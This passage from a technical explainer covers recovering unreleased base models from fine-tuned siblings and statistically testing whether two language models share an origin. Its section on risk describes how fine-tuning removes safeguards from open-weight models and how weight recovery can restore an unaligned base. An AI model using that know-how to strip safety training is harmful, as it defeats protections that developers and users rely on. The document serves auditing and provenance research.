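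Spectral DeTuning could not have recovered the base model of gpt-oss-20b, because it needs several siblings and gpt-oss-20b was a single release. The larger gpt-oss-120b is not a sibling, because models of different sizes have different bases. Despite its name, gpt-oss-20b-base is a child of gpt-oss-20b, and its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists it as a fine-tune. It also retains the earlier training. Morris found that it sometimes acted like a polite chatbot when a prompt was written as a conversation, and that it could still carry out reasoning tasks in OpenAI's original chat format, though less well.

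Traces of earlier training can remain even when a behavioural test finds none. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained language models with between 2 and 8 billion weights in three stages. In the first stage, a model learned a behaviour, such as giving safe answers or writing with positive sentiment. In the second, they trained it in the opposite direction and picked the checkpoint whose score was closest to the original model's. They then repeated the first stage. Models that had spent longer in the first stage relearned the behaviour faster, although all started the third stage with about the same score.

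Huang and colleagues therefore advise against auditing alignment by behaviour alone. They inferred the traces from the speed of relearning rather than locating them in the weights, and they tested only supervised fine-tuning on limited data. Still, their result suggests that matching behaviour is not enough to show that a "recovered" model really contains an unreleased base. A developer can check by comparing the model's weights with the originals. Accurate weight recovery leaves no trace of the separate fine-tunes, because it returns the weights from before they began, but any training that all the releases share remains.

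### What weight recovery adds to the risk

Further training can often remove the safeguards from a model with public weights. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six defences against this, and in all 72 defended runs the model ended more harmful than it was at release. Outsiders can therefore obtain an unaligned model without recovering an unaligned base. Horwitz and colleagues emphasise the risk that outsiders will obtain a version without restraints, but anyone who publishes even one aligned model already accepts much of that risk.

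Weight recovery makes that outcome easier to achieve and more exact. It takes minutes, needs no training data, and restores the base's full abilities, including any that fine-tuning weakened. For most developers, though, losing exclusive access to the base is probably worse. A company may keep a base unreleased because it was expensive to train or because it wants to control what others build on it. Once outsiders have the weights, they can fine-tune the base for any purpose.

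The method also separates each fine-tune into the base and its adapter, so it exposes the work of everyone who released a sibling. A competitor could take one company's adapter and combine it with another's. Recovering the base may also put privacy at risk. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) describes a method that uses a fine-tune and its base to find data approximating what the fine-tune was trained on. A developer who withholds the base currently denies outsiders one of those two checkpoints. Sharma and Trivedi (2026) found in *Representational Inertia* that fine-tuned models remain compatible with their base's internal activations. With the base, others can exploit this compatibility either to undo safety training or to suppress harmful behaviour that fine-tuning introduced.

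### A decision sequence for a host

A developer who has the base can test for exposure directly, by running Spectral DeTuning on the planned release together with every public sibling and comparing the result with the true weights. The test has to come before publication, because nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded. A host usually doesn't have the base and has to judge from what it knows about the releases:

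1. Is the base already public? If it is, the release cannot expose it, and the host can stop here. The host should check the exact version, since Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 have the same design but different weights.

2. Does the developer ship the adapter separately? An adapter file does not contain the base weights, so publishing the adapter alone does not reveal them. But if the developer publishes a merged model and also that model's adapter, anyone can subtract one from the other and obtain the base from a single release. Adapter files left in an old version of a repository count as well.

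3. How many merged siblings exist? The host should count those under other accounts and on other sites, because an attacker can combine them all. Recovery is possible in principle from three upwards, and Horwitz and colleagues demonstrated it with five. A developer's fifth release can therefore expose a base that the first four did not.

4. At what rank did the developers train the adapters? The host can estimate this by subtracting the siblings in pairs. Five siblings at rank 16 or below are a serious exposure on the 2024 evidence. At ranks of 32 to 64, recovery took between 5 and 12 models, so a host with fewer siblings than that has some margin, but only against the method as published. If the differences have nearly full rank, the developers may have trained every weight, or the models may have different bases. Spectral DeTuning does not work in either case.

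5. What training do all the siblings share? Recovery returns the last weights that they had in common, so the releases expose an unaligned base only if the siblings branched off before alignment. The files alone cannot show whether they did, so the host has to ask the developer.

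## Testing whether two models of the same design are related

When the difference between two models' weights has full rank, subtracting one from the other can't show whether the models are related. An auditor can instead measure how similar the weights are, but must also know how similar the weights of unrelated models would be.

### Why a similarity score needs a baseline

A light fine-tune is easy to recognise because its weights have barely moved from its base's. Longer training moves them further, and they can end up as far from the base as an unrelated model's weights. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured the distance between the weights of Meta's Llama 2 7B and those of other models. The distance to a fine-tune could be large or small, depending on the training data and method, so Xu and colleagues concluded that they could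 not use distance to verify that one model descends from another.

Unrelated models can also score above zero. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tried an older similarity measure on which two fine-tunes of Llama 2 scored 1.0 and AmberChat, which was trained from a separate random start, scored 0.13. The 0.13 alone would not be enough to distinguish a weak sign of common origin from the score that unrelated models normally get. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, note that most weight-comparison methods produce a score of this kind. The user has to calibrate a threshold on pairs whose relationship is already known.

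A p-value provides the missing baseline by giving the probability that two unrelated models would score at least as high as the pair under test. An auditor who treats pairs as related only when p is 0.01 or lower will wrongly flag about 1% of unrelated pairs, whatever the models' size or design.

The chance that two models are unrelated depends partly on how common related pairs are among those tested, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean that this chance is 1%. A host that compared 1,000 unrelated models with one another would run 499,500 tests and could expect about 5,000 p-values of 0.01 or lower. Large searches therefore need a much stricter threshold.

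### Shuffled copies of a model

To calculate a p-value, the auditor needs to know how unrelated pairs score. Training hundreds of new models to find out would be far too expensive. Zhu and colleagues instead produce the comparison scores from the two models being tested. Their method requires the models to have the same design and ordinary training histories, which they call the constrained setting.

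The null hypothesis, the assumption that the test could reject, is that the two models started from independent random weights. Only the starting weights count as random. The training data, their order and every other choice are part of a fixed training procedure, and the two developers may have made the same choices.

The test relies on a symmetry in the network's design. Each layer of a language model contains a block, the multilayer perceptron, that expands its input into a longer list of numbers and then shrinks it again. Each number in the longer list comes from one hidden unit. In Llama-type models, a hidden unit has one row in a "gate" matrix G, one row in an "up" matrix U and one column in a "down" matrix D. For an input x, the block computes

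D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

where σ is a fixed function applied to each entry and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Multiplying by D adds up the contributions of all the units, so their order makes no difference. Moving unit 5 to position 1 in all three matrices, and shifting the others along, leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

The order of the units comes from the random starting weights. A given set of starting weights is exactly as likely as the same weights with the units in another order. The usual training methods update every unit by the same rule, whatever its position, so starting with the units in a different order would have produced the same model with its units in that order. The developer was therefore equally likely to have produced a shuffled copy of the finished model, and an auditor can make such a copy without any training.

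Suppose a layer has three hidden units, which can be arranged in six orders. A fine-tune inherits its base's order, so the two models match best when the base's units are left in their original order. If the models are independent, each of the six orders is equally likely to match best, so the original order has a one in six chance of doing so.

### Ranking the real pair

Real layers have far too many orders to try them all, so Zhu and colleagues sample some at random:

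1. Calculate the similarity score of the real pair.
2. Shuffle the hidden units of one model at random, and score the shuffled copy against the other model.
3. Repeat step 2 a fixed number of times, such as 99.
4. Count the shuffled copies that score higher than the real pair, add 1, and divide by the number of copies plus 1. A random draw settles any ties.

With 99 copies there are 100 scores, including the real one. If the models are independent, the real score is equally likely to take any rank, so it ranks first 1% of the time. If 62 copies score higher, the p-value is 63/100. If none does, it is 1/100, the smallest p-value possible with 99 permutations.

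The added 1 counts the real arrangement, which is one of the equally likely orders. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, warn that genomics papers often understate such p-values by about 1/m, where m is the number of permutations.

The guarantee about false alarms holds for any similarity score; a badly chosen score only makes the test more likely to miss related pairs. Even the distance between weights, which Xu and colleagues had rejected, separated related from unrelated models once Zhu and colleagues ranked it against the distances to shuffled copies. They suggest that the ranking standardises the distances. A heavily retrained model is far from its base, but even further from shuffled versions of it.

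The drawback is that very small p-values take a lot of computation. To get one below a millionth, an auditor would have to compare billions of weights for each of about a million shuffled copies.

### A faster version

Zhu and colleagues avoid the repeated shuffling by checking whether similar units occupy the same positions. They take the up matrix of one layer from both models and calculate the cosine similarity between every row of one and every row of the other. They then use standard software to find the one-to-one pairing of units with the highest total similarity. If the models are related, most units should pair with the unit at the same position, whereas if they are independent, every pairing is equally likely, by the same argument as before.

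Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the pairing follows the original order. For h units, it is

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

where d is the difference between a unit's position in one model and its partner's position in the other. A perfect match gives 1, and a random order gives a value near 0.

For example, suppose two layers have five units each, and every unit pairs with its counterpart except units 3 and 4, which are swapped. The squared differences add up to 2, so r is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Of the 120 possible orders, only five give an r that high or higher: the original order and the four that swap one pair of neighbours. The p-value is therefore 5/120, or about 0.04.

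For larger layers, a standard formula based on the t-distribution converts r into a p-value. Each layer of Llama 2 7B has 11,008 hidden units, so a correlation of only 0.1 gives a p-value below 10⁻²⁵. A layer can therefore change a lot and still provide strong evidence that the models are related.

The researchers also tested a version that pairs units by their activations. They fed random text tokens to both models, recorded how strongly each hidden unit responded, and paired units with similar responses. This requires running both models, whereas the weight version needs only their weight files. Ahmed's *LLM Model Tracing* provides code for both versions, which takes the names of two models on Hugging Face as input.

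### Combining the layers

Each layer gives its own p-value. Reordering the units of one layer does not affect the order in any other, so if the models are independent, the layers' p-values are independent of one another. Fisher's method can therefore combine them. It multiplies the sum of their natural logarithms by −2 and compares the result with a chi-square distribution with 2L degrees of freedom, where L is the number of layers.

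For two layers the calculation reduces to k(1 − ln k), where k is the product of the two p-values. If both are 0.05, k is 0.0025 and the combined p-value is 0.0025 × 6.99, or about 0.017. The product alone would overstate the evidence, because other combinations, such as 0.01 and 0.25, are just as extreme. Two p-values of 0.5 combine to about 0.6. But even weak evidence adds up if it appears in every layer. If each of the 32 layers in Llama 2 7B had a p-value of 0.05, the combined p-value would be about 10⁻¹⁴.

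Fisher's method is valid only for independent p-values. The gate and up matrices of one layer keep their units in the same order, so an auditor can't count their tests as independent evidence. When Zhu and colleagues tested many kinds of matrix in one pair of models, they didn't combine the p-values because they were no longer independent.

### Results on Llama-type models

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 public models that share the Llama-7B design and have documented origins. These form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related. Both matching tests gave every related pair a p-value at or below about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, where 64-bit arithmetic runs out of precision. The distance test gave every related pair a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 permutations. For the 141 unrelated pairs, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be.

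The table shows eight of the comparisons, all with Llama 2 7B:

| Compared with Llama 2 7B | Related? | p, distance | p, matched weights | p, matched activations | Output divergence (log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B (the original) | No | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 | −11.10 |
| Vicuna 1.1 | No | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.64 | −10.40 |
| Amber | No | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 | −10.69 |
| OpenLLaMA | No | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.71 | −8.38 |
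| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | 0.01 | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ | −10.87 |
| Code Llama | Yes | 0.01 | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ | −10.62 |
| Llemma | Yes | 0.01 | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ | −10.24 |
| Orca 2 | Yes | 0.01 | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ | −10.34 |

Names are a poor guide to these relationships. Vicuna 1.5 descends from Llama 2, but Vicuna 1.1 does not. Llama 2 is unrelated to the original LLaMA, although Meta made both.

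Llemma, a model for mathematics, is the hardest related case in the table. It descends from Llama 2 through further training on 750 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. Its hidden units were still similar enough to Llama 2's for the tests to pair them correctly.

The weight test also worked on models with 70 billion weights. Comparing Llama 2 70B with two models independent of it gave p-values of 0.571 (Llama 3.1 70B) and 0.539 (Palmyra-Fin-70B), while comparing it with the leaked model Miqu-70B gave the lowest value the software could store. These results show how the tests perform on ordinary public fine-tunes, but they are weak evidence of how the tests would perform on models whose developers tried to hide where the weights came from.

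### Models that share data but not starting weights

Two models that learn from the same text might develop similar weights without any common origin. To check whether this would cause false alarms, Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the OLMo 7B design on the same dataset. The models had separate random starts and saw the data in different orders. The researchers compared them at four points during training:

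| Training tokens | p, matched weights | p, matched activations | p, distance | Output divergence (log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.641 | 0.119 | 0.07 | −11.81 |
| 1 billion | 0.789 | 0.483 | 0.06 | −11.05 |
| 10 billion | 0.707 | 0.277 | 0.93 | −11.28 |
| 18 billion | 0.819 | 0.141 | 0.64 | −11.03 |

None of the twelve p-values is below 0.05, and they do not fall steadily as training goes on. Eighteen billion tokens is less than 1% of Llama 2's training, so this control covers only the early part of a full run. But the unrelated Llama-type models had finished training, and the test produced no excess of false alarms on them either.

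Other researchers reached the same result with different tests. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that biases a model has before training persist through it. Models from different random starts kept distinct biases even when they were trained on the same data in the same order. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models, one for each combination of two random starts and two datasets. Their test linked the models that shared a start. Models that shared only a dataset had some similar patterns in their attention matrices, but no significant match.

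### Why comparing outputs doesn't work as well

Comparing outputs would be more convenient, since it needs no access to the weights. Zhu and colleagues tried this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two models differ in the probabilities they assign to the next token. In the Llama table, the original LLaMA's outputs were the closest to Llama 2's, even though the two models are unrelated. Code Llama, which is descended from Llama 2, was further away than both the original LLaMA and Amber, so no cut-off separates related models from unrelated ones.

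The two OLMo models show the same problem. At every checkpoint, their outputs were more similar than those of Llama 2 and any of its four descendants in the table, although comparisons between different designs are only rough.

Models can behave alike because they have learned the same language. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of models trained from different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. The predictions became more alike early in training and then diverged. Late in training, the larger models' predictions slowly converged again, but the smaller models' never did. If this pattern continues at larger sizes, similar outputs will be even weaker evidence of shared weights.

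Shuffling hidden units can't turn output divergence into a p-value, because every shuffled copy gives the same outputs and therefore the same score. A test based on outputs needs another source of randomness. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the random order of the base model's training data. Language models tend to memorize their most recent training data best, and fine-tunes inherit this pattern. In tests on more than 40 fine-tunes, the p-value was about 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. But the tester has to know the order of the base model's training data, which usually only its developer knows.

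### What the tests assume

The guarantee about false alarms requires assumptions only about the model whose units the auditor shuffles. A developer who suspects that someone has copied their model can therefore shuffle its units and rely on what they know about its training, without trusting the other party's claims.

The distribution of a hidden unit's random starting weights must not depend on the unit's position. Standard methods meet this condition because they draw every hidden unit's weights from the same distribution. A developer who gave units different starting weights according to their position would break it. If the model is a fine-tune, the condition applies to its earliest ancestor's starting weights, and all later training counts as part of the procedure.

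Training must also treat all units alike, whatever their position. The common optimisers, including stochastic gradient descent and Adam, do so. Zhu and colleagues give a contrived exception where a unit's learning rate depends on its position. If two developers both trained this way, units at the same position might become similar in unrelated models, and the p-value would then be too small.

Dropout is a more realistic exception. It switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, so in any one run some positions miss steps that others do not. The researchers prove that the guarantee still holds if one treats these choices as random too, and note that language model developers rarely use dropout now.

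The two remaining conditions affect the test's ability to find related models. Both models need the same number of hidden units, so the test cannot handle a fine-tune whose developer removed some of them. The units must also still be in their inherited order. Anyone can fine-tune a model and then shuffle its hidden units without affecting its outputs. The result is then indistinguishable from the test's own shuffled copies, and the p-value could be anything between 0 and 1. A high p-value therefore doesn't prove that two models are independent. Zhu and colleagues have another test that tolerates such shuffling, though it doesn't give exact p-values.

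### What a small p-value establishes

If the assumptions hold, a very small p-value shows that the two models' weights have a common starting point. Usually one model descends from the other or both descend from a third. But two models also count as related if they began from the same random seed, even if neither developer used the other's trained weights. Zhang and Goldstein's four-model experiment produced such matches between models trained on different data. An auditor should therefore check whether the models might share a seed, especially if they come from the same organisation.

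The shuffling argument also explains why a distilled model counts as independent if it began from its own random weights. Shuffling the teacher's hidden units would leave its outputs unchanged, so the student would have learned exactly the same weights. The order of the teacher's units therefore can't affect the student through those outputs, and the test can't detect the distillation. This means the test can't be used to enforce a licence that forbids training other models on a model's outputs.

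However, a model with "distilled" in its name may have inherited weights from its teacher. Zhu and colleagues class DistilGPT-2 as related to GPT-2, and a variant of their shuffle-tolerant test gave the pair a score of about 10⁻⁶³. Developers sometimes build a student from part of the teacher's weights before distilling, which would explain the result.

The p-value does not show which model was derived from the other. Swapping the two models, such as Llama 2 and Llemma, reverses every pairing but leaves the squared differences in position unchanged, so the correlation stays the same. Two models with the same parent also test as related, because both inherited the order of the parent's units. The test links Llemma equally to Code Llama, its direct parent, and to Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues leave finding direct parents to future work.

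The combined p-value doesn't measure how much two models share, because a single copied layer can make it tiny. Suppose a developer copied one layer out of 32 and trained the rest from a new random start. If the copied layer had a p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁰ and the others 0.5 each, Fisher's method would still give a combined value below 10⁻²⁵⁰. An auditor who wants to know what was copied has to look at the separate p-values. StripedHyena-Nous-7B, for example, is a hybrid that took some of its layers from Mistral-7B. In its first layer, one of the attention matrices matched Mistral's with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁹, while the up matrix had a p-value of 0.716.

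## Comparing models after pruning, long retraining or rearrangement of weights

The tests in the previous section compare hidden units position by position, so they need two models with the same number of units, still in their inherited order. Developers often break this condition for engineering reasons, such as making a model small enough for a phone, and someone can also break it to disguise a copied model. Several newer methods are designed to detect a shared origin even when this condition fails. None has a proven false-alarm rate like the permutation test's, so the evidence for them comes from their results on models of known history.

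### What breaks a direct comparison

Pruning removes parts of a model to make it smaller. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which reduced the layers from 32 to 28 and the hidden units in each layer from 14,336 to 8,192. The model's width, the number of values one layer passes to the next, fell from 4,096 to 3,072. The two models' weight matrices therefore have different shapes, so an auditor can't subtract one from the other. Upcycling instead enlarges a model by adding layers or by turning parts of each layer into several parallel "experts".

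Quantised copies sometimes store their weights in a different file layout. For this reason, *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had to leave seven quantised models out of a direct comparison of weights. Long retraining keeps the shapes of the weight tensors but changes their values. Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model, was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens after its base model's training, more than twice as many as Llama 2 was trained on in total.

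Finally, reordering a model's hidden units leaves its outputs unchanged, as do some rescalings and rotations of its weights. A test for contested cases should give the same answer for all of these equivalent versions, but the weight-matching test in the previous section does not. When Zhu and colleagues used it to compare Llama 2 7B with a rearranged copy that had identical outputs, the p-value was 0.517, which is no evidence that the two are related.

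### Why the pre-trained weights still show

A fine-tuned model may differ from its base in nearly every weight and still keep most of the structure it learned in pre-training. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) draws on a singular value analysis by Staats, Thamm and Rosenow. In a pre-trained matrix, the largest singular values are well above the range expected of a random matrix, and removing the corresponding components badly damages the model's predictions. Fine-tuning mainly affects the directions with small singular values.

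It makes sense that the largest components survive fine-tuning if fine-tuning refines abilities the model already has, since training that destroyed them would have to rebuild what they do. Most similarity measures also give more weight to large components, so they mainly reflect the pre-trained part. Wang and colleagues compared the singular values of Llama 2 7B's attention matrices with those of four descendants and four unrelated models. The differences from the descendants, including the heavily retrained Llemma, were negligible compared with the differences from the unrelated models.

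The argument is weaker for models like Qwen2.5-Coder, because training on trillions of tokens is closer to a second pre-training than to a refinement. Researchers have to measure how much of the base model survives in each case.

### Matching gate and up activations

For what they call the unconstrained setting, Zhu and colleagues designed a test that ignores the positions of the units. Anyone who reorders the rows of the gate matrix G must reorder the rows of the up matrix U in the same way to preserve the outputs, and the test relies on this link. For one layer, the test has four steps:

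1. Run both models on the same text. For each hidden unit, record its gate activations (its entries in Gx) and its up activations (its entries in Ux).
2. Pair the units of one model with those of the other so that the total similarity of their gate activations is as high as possible.
3. Pair the units again, using only their up activations.
4. Calculate Spearman's correlation between the two pairings, and convert it to a value between 0 and 1 as in the position-based test.

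If the models are related, the gate and up pairings should match each unit to the same partner, even if that partner has moved. If the models are independent, the gate pairing should not help predict the up pairing.

Suppose a layer has three units, and a copied model has moved unit 1 to position 2, unit 2 to position 3 and unit 3 to position 1. Both pairings are 2, 3, 1, so their correlation is 1. The position-based test would compare 2, 3, 1 with the original order 1, 2, 3 and give a correlation of −0.5.

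The result behaves like a p-value in practice, but nobody has proved that it is one. On the 21 Llama-type models, the results for the 141 independent pairs were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, while the result for every related pair was below 10⁻³⁰⁷. The models descend from only six bases, so the 141 pairs cover only 15 different combinations of unrelated bases.

The two OLMo models that shared data but not starting weights are a harder control. Their results were 0.809 after 100 million training tokens, 0.443 after 1 billion, 0.343 after 10 billion and 0.027 after 18 billion. Zhu and colleagues see no false alarm here, and 0.027 is still far from the values for related models. But the results fall at every step and come from a single pair of models early in training, so it would be worth running the control for longer.

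The researchers also tested whether the method still works after a layer is replaced. They took Vicuna 1.5, a fine-tune of Llama 2, and replaced one of its 32 multilayer perceptrons with a randomly initialized one. They trained the new block to reproduce the old block's outputs, compared it with the corresponding block in Llama 2, and repeated this for every layer. In 30 of the 32 layers the result was below 10⁻³⁰⁰. The weakest result was about 10⁻²⁶, in layer 31, where the new block reproduced the old block's outputs poorly.

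The replaced block matched the original even though it had inherited no weights, because it had learned to do the same job with similar units. For an auditor, a match in one layer can therefore mean that someone trained that layer to imitate the original's internal computation. Doing so would have required the original's weights, whereas ordinary distillation requires only its outputs.

The same effect lets the test cover models without a gate matrix, such as GPT-2. For each model, the auditor trains a small gated block to imitate a layer, then compares the two blocks. A fine-tune of GPT-2 scored about 10⁻⁶¹ against its base, and three unrelated pairs scored between 0.36 and 0.77.

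### Tracing Llama 3.2 to layers of Llama 3.1

The test can compare individual layers even if they have different numbers of hidden units, so it can show which layers a pruned model kept. Zhu and colleagues compared each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B with each of the 28 layers of Llama 3.2 3B, and counted a result below 0.0001 as a match. If the results were true p-values, these 896 comparisons would produce about 0.09 false matches on average.

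Each of the smaller model's 28 layers matched a different layer of the larger model, in the same order. The larger model's unmatched layers were 11, 17, 23 and 29, so Meta seems to have dropped every sixth layer starting from the eleventh. In the first layer, the surviving hidden units came from across the original 14,336, not just the first 8,192.

Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers and half the original width, was harder to trace. The paper describes the origin of each layer as identified, but its results match only 13 of the 16:

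| Layers of Llama 3.2 1B | Matching layers of Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 1 to 6 |
| 7 to 11 | 9, 12, 15, 18, 21 |
| 12 to 14 | No match |
| 15 and 16 | 31 and 32 |

The pattern suggests layers 24, 27 and 30 for the missing three, but the test did not confirm this. Meta had already announced that it pruned both models from the 8B model, so the experiment tests the method on a known relationship and adds detail about how Meta pruned them.

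### Aligning the models before comparing them

An auditor may prefer not to run the models at all. The method of Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, needs only the weight files. It begins with the embedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each coordinate of the model's width. Tokens keep their identity when someone rearranges a model, so they provide fixed points for working out which coordinate is which:

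1. Keep only the tokens that both vocabularies contain.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between every column of one embedding matrix and every column of the other.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing of columns with the highest total similarity, ignoring signs. This is known as an assignment problem, and standard software solves it exactly. Note which pairs have opposite signs.
4. Apply the same reordering and sign changes to the query and key matrices in every layer. These are the attention matrices that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on.
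5. Compare the corresponding matrices with centred kernel alignment, and average the scores over all layers.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) deals with rotations that the pairing cannot undo. It replaces each matrix with a table of the similarities between its own rows, then measures how well the two tables agree. For matrices X and Y with equally many rows, the tables are K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, and the score is

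CKA = H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) × H(L, L))

where H centres both tables and adds up the products of their matching entries. Rotating all the rows of X together changes X but leaves the similarities between its rows, and therefore K, unchanged.

The ordinary CKA formula gives scores that are too high when the matrices have few rows and many columns. Tang and colleagues generated two unrelated random matrices with 200 rows and 8,192 columns, and the formula gave a score of 0.976. A corrected formula, which Zeng and colleagues also use, reduced the score to 0.001.

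They tested 60 related pairs, ten for each of six kinds of change: supervised fine-tuning, continued pre-training, reinforcement learning, pruning, upcycling, and extension to images or sound. They also compared every pair within two groups of unrelated models, ten with about 7 billion weights and ten with about 13 billion. The highest similarity among these 90 pairs was 1.5%. Eight fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B scored between 96.8% and 99.99% against their base.

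Every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random related pair outscores a random unrelated one, was therefore 1.0. Zeng and colleagues report most of the individual results as standard deviations above the average unrelated pair. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on 5.5 trillion further tokens, scored 135 standard deviations above that average when compared with its base model. This corresponds to a similarity of about 38%, estimated from pairs for which both figures are reported. An earlier fingerprint, HuRef, placed the same pair only 0.57 standard deviations from its own unrelated average, so it did not reveal the relationship.

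The weakest related pair is Llama 3 8B and a model pruned from it, listed as Llama3-1B, at 12 standard deviations above the average. The pruned model is probably the same 1B model whose layers were hard to trace above. This score is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it is a similarity of only about 3.8% and the highest unrelated pair scored four standard deviations above the average. The unrelated pairs also all consisted of models of similar size, and nobody has shown the baseline needed here, which is how high an unrelated 1B model and 8B model would score.

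### Comparing singular values of attention products

GhostSpec, a method from Wang and colleagues, uses the singular values of matrices. These stay the same if someone reorders or rotates a matrix's rows or columns, so the method does not need to align coordinates.

1. In every layer, multiply the query and key matrices together, and multiply the value and output matrices together. A model uses these matrices in pairs, so a change to one that the other undoes disappears from the product.
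2. Calculate the singular values of both products. Keep the largest and rescale them to run from 0 to 1.
3. For every layer of one model and every layer of the other, calculate the average squared difference between their singular values.
4. Find the best way to line up the layers in order. The procedure may skip layers in the deeper model, but each skip adds a small penalty.
5. Convert the average difference along this path to a similarity score.

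A score of 0.85 or above counts as related. Identical models score 0.976 rather than 1 because of the curve used for the conversion. A second version of the method compares how the average singular value rises and falls from layer to layer.

The table compares GhostSpec with a cosine comparison of the raw weights, using Llama 2 7B as the reference:

| Compared with Llama 2 7B | Raw weights | GhostSpec |
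|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5, a fine-tune | 0.999 | 0.976 |
| Llemma, retrained on 750 billion tokens | 0.505 | 0.953 |
| Copy with reordered units | 0.386 | 0.976 |
| Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B, pruned | 0.000 | 0.889 |
| Camelidae 8x7B, upcycled | 0.020 | 0.976 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, unrelated | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| OPT 6.7B, unrelated | 0.000 | 0.503 |

GhostSpec identifies all five relatives, but its score for OPT is high for an unrelated model. GhostSpec compares singular values, which measure the strength of a matrix's components but not their directions, so two unrelated matrices can have similar values. The cosine and CKA scores also use the directions, which probably explains why they distinguish unrelated models more clearly.

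On 63 pairs built around Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, the two versions of GhostSpec had F1 scores of 0.987 and 0.973. F1 is 1 only if a method flags every related pair and no unrelated one. Wang and colleagues chose the cut-offs that gave the best F1 on these same pairs, so the scores are somewhat inflated. They then applied the cut-offs unchanged to 12 new pairs from the Qwen2.5 3B and 32B families. Both versions classified all 12 correctly, but with the second version, one of the four unrelated pairs scored 0.6097, just below the cut-off of 0.61.

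GhostSpec's main advantage for a host is speed. Calculating the singular values of an 8-billion-weight model took 132 seconds, but the host has to do this only once per model. Comparing two stored sets then takes less than a second, while AWM takes up to 30 seconds for each pair. For the 499,500 pairs in a collection of 1,000 models, AWM could take up to 173 days on one graphics card, compared with about three days for GhostSpec.

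### Removing structure that all trained models share

Some similarities between models come from training in general. In a residual block, the model adds the block's output to its input, so the block only has to learn a correction. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) multiply the block's output weight matrix by its input weight matrix. The product M is a square matrix whose rows and columns both stand for the model's shared coordinates. Training pushes the diagonal entries of M in the same direction, usually below zero.

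The diagonal pattern also appears in independently trained models. In six families of language models, it was strong enough to pair every block's input matrix with its own output matrix. It did not appear in a 24-layer image network that the researchers trained without residual connections. The pattern alone had an AUC of 0.417 as a test of ancestry, which is worse than guessing.

Thakur and Khoury therefore remove it before comparing anything:

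1. Calculate M for every block of both models.
2. Subtract the average diagonal entry from each diagonal entry. In symbols, R = M − (tr(M)/d)I, where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal, d is the width and I is the identity matrix.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between the remainders R for every pair of blocks.
4. Match the blocks one to one for the highest total, and average the similarities of the matched blocks.

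Two invented 2 by 2 products, one with rows (−5, 1) and (−1, −5) and the other with rows (−5, 1) and (1, −5), have a cosine similarity of 50/52, or 0.96, largely because they share the same diagonal. Centring them by subtracting −5 from each diagonal entry leaves rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) in the first and (0, 1) and (1, 0) in the second, which have a similarity of 0. The effect is smaller in real models. In a set of GPT-2-style models, centring reduced the average similarity of independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

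Reordering a block's hidden units changes neither M nor the outputs. When the researchers reordered the units in fine-tunes from four public model families, their score changed by less than 10⁻⁷, while plain cosine similarity fell by at least 0.93.

The GPT-2-style models had 30 million weights each, and the test used three base models with their descendants:

| Compared with its base or teacher | Pairs | Average score | Lowest score |
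|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised to 8 or 6 bits | 6 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Merged LoRA adapter | 3 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Fine-tuned | 3 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Pruned by 30% to 70% | 9 | 0.937 | 0.855 |
| Distilled student | 3 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Independent model | 21 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

The distilled students scored no higher than unrelated models. This is weak evidence about distillation in general, because it had raised these students' agreement with the teacher by only 1.4 percentage points. A better reason to expect low scores is that a student trained from a fresh initialization can't learn the numbering of its teacher's shared coordinates, or the order of its hidden units, from outputs. The score compares entries at the same coordinates, and these would not correspond between the two models.

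For the same reason, the score depends on the shared coordinates still having the same numbering in both models. AWM restores the numbering in its first steps, but Thakur and Khoury's method does not, so a low score from their method doesn't rule out a common origin.

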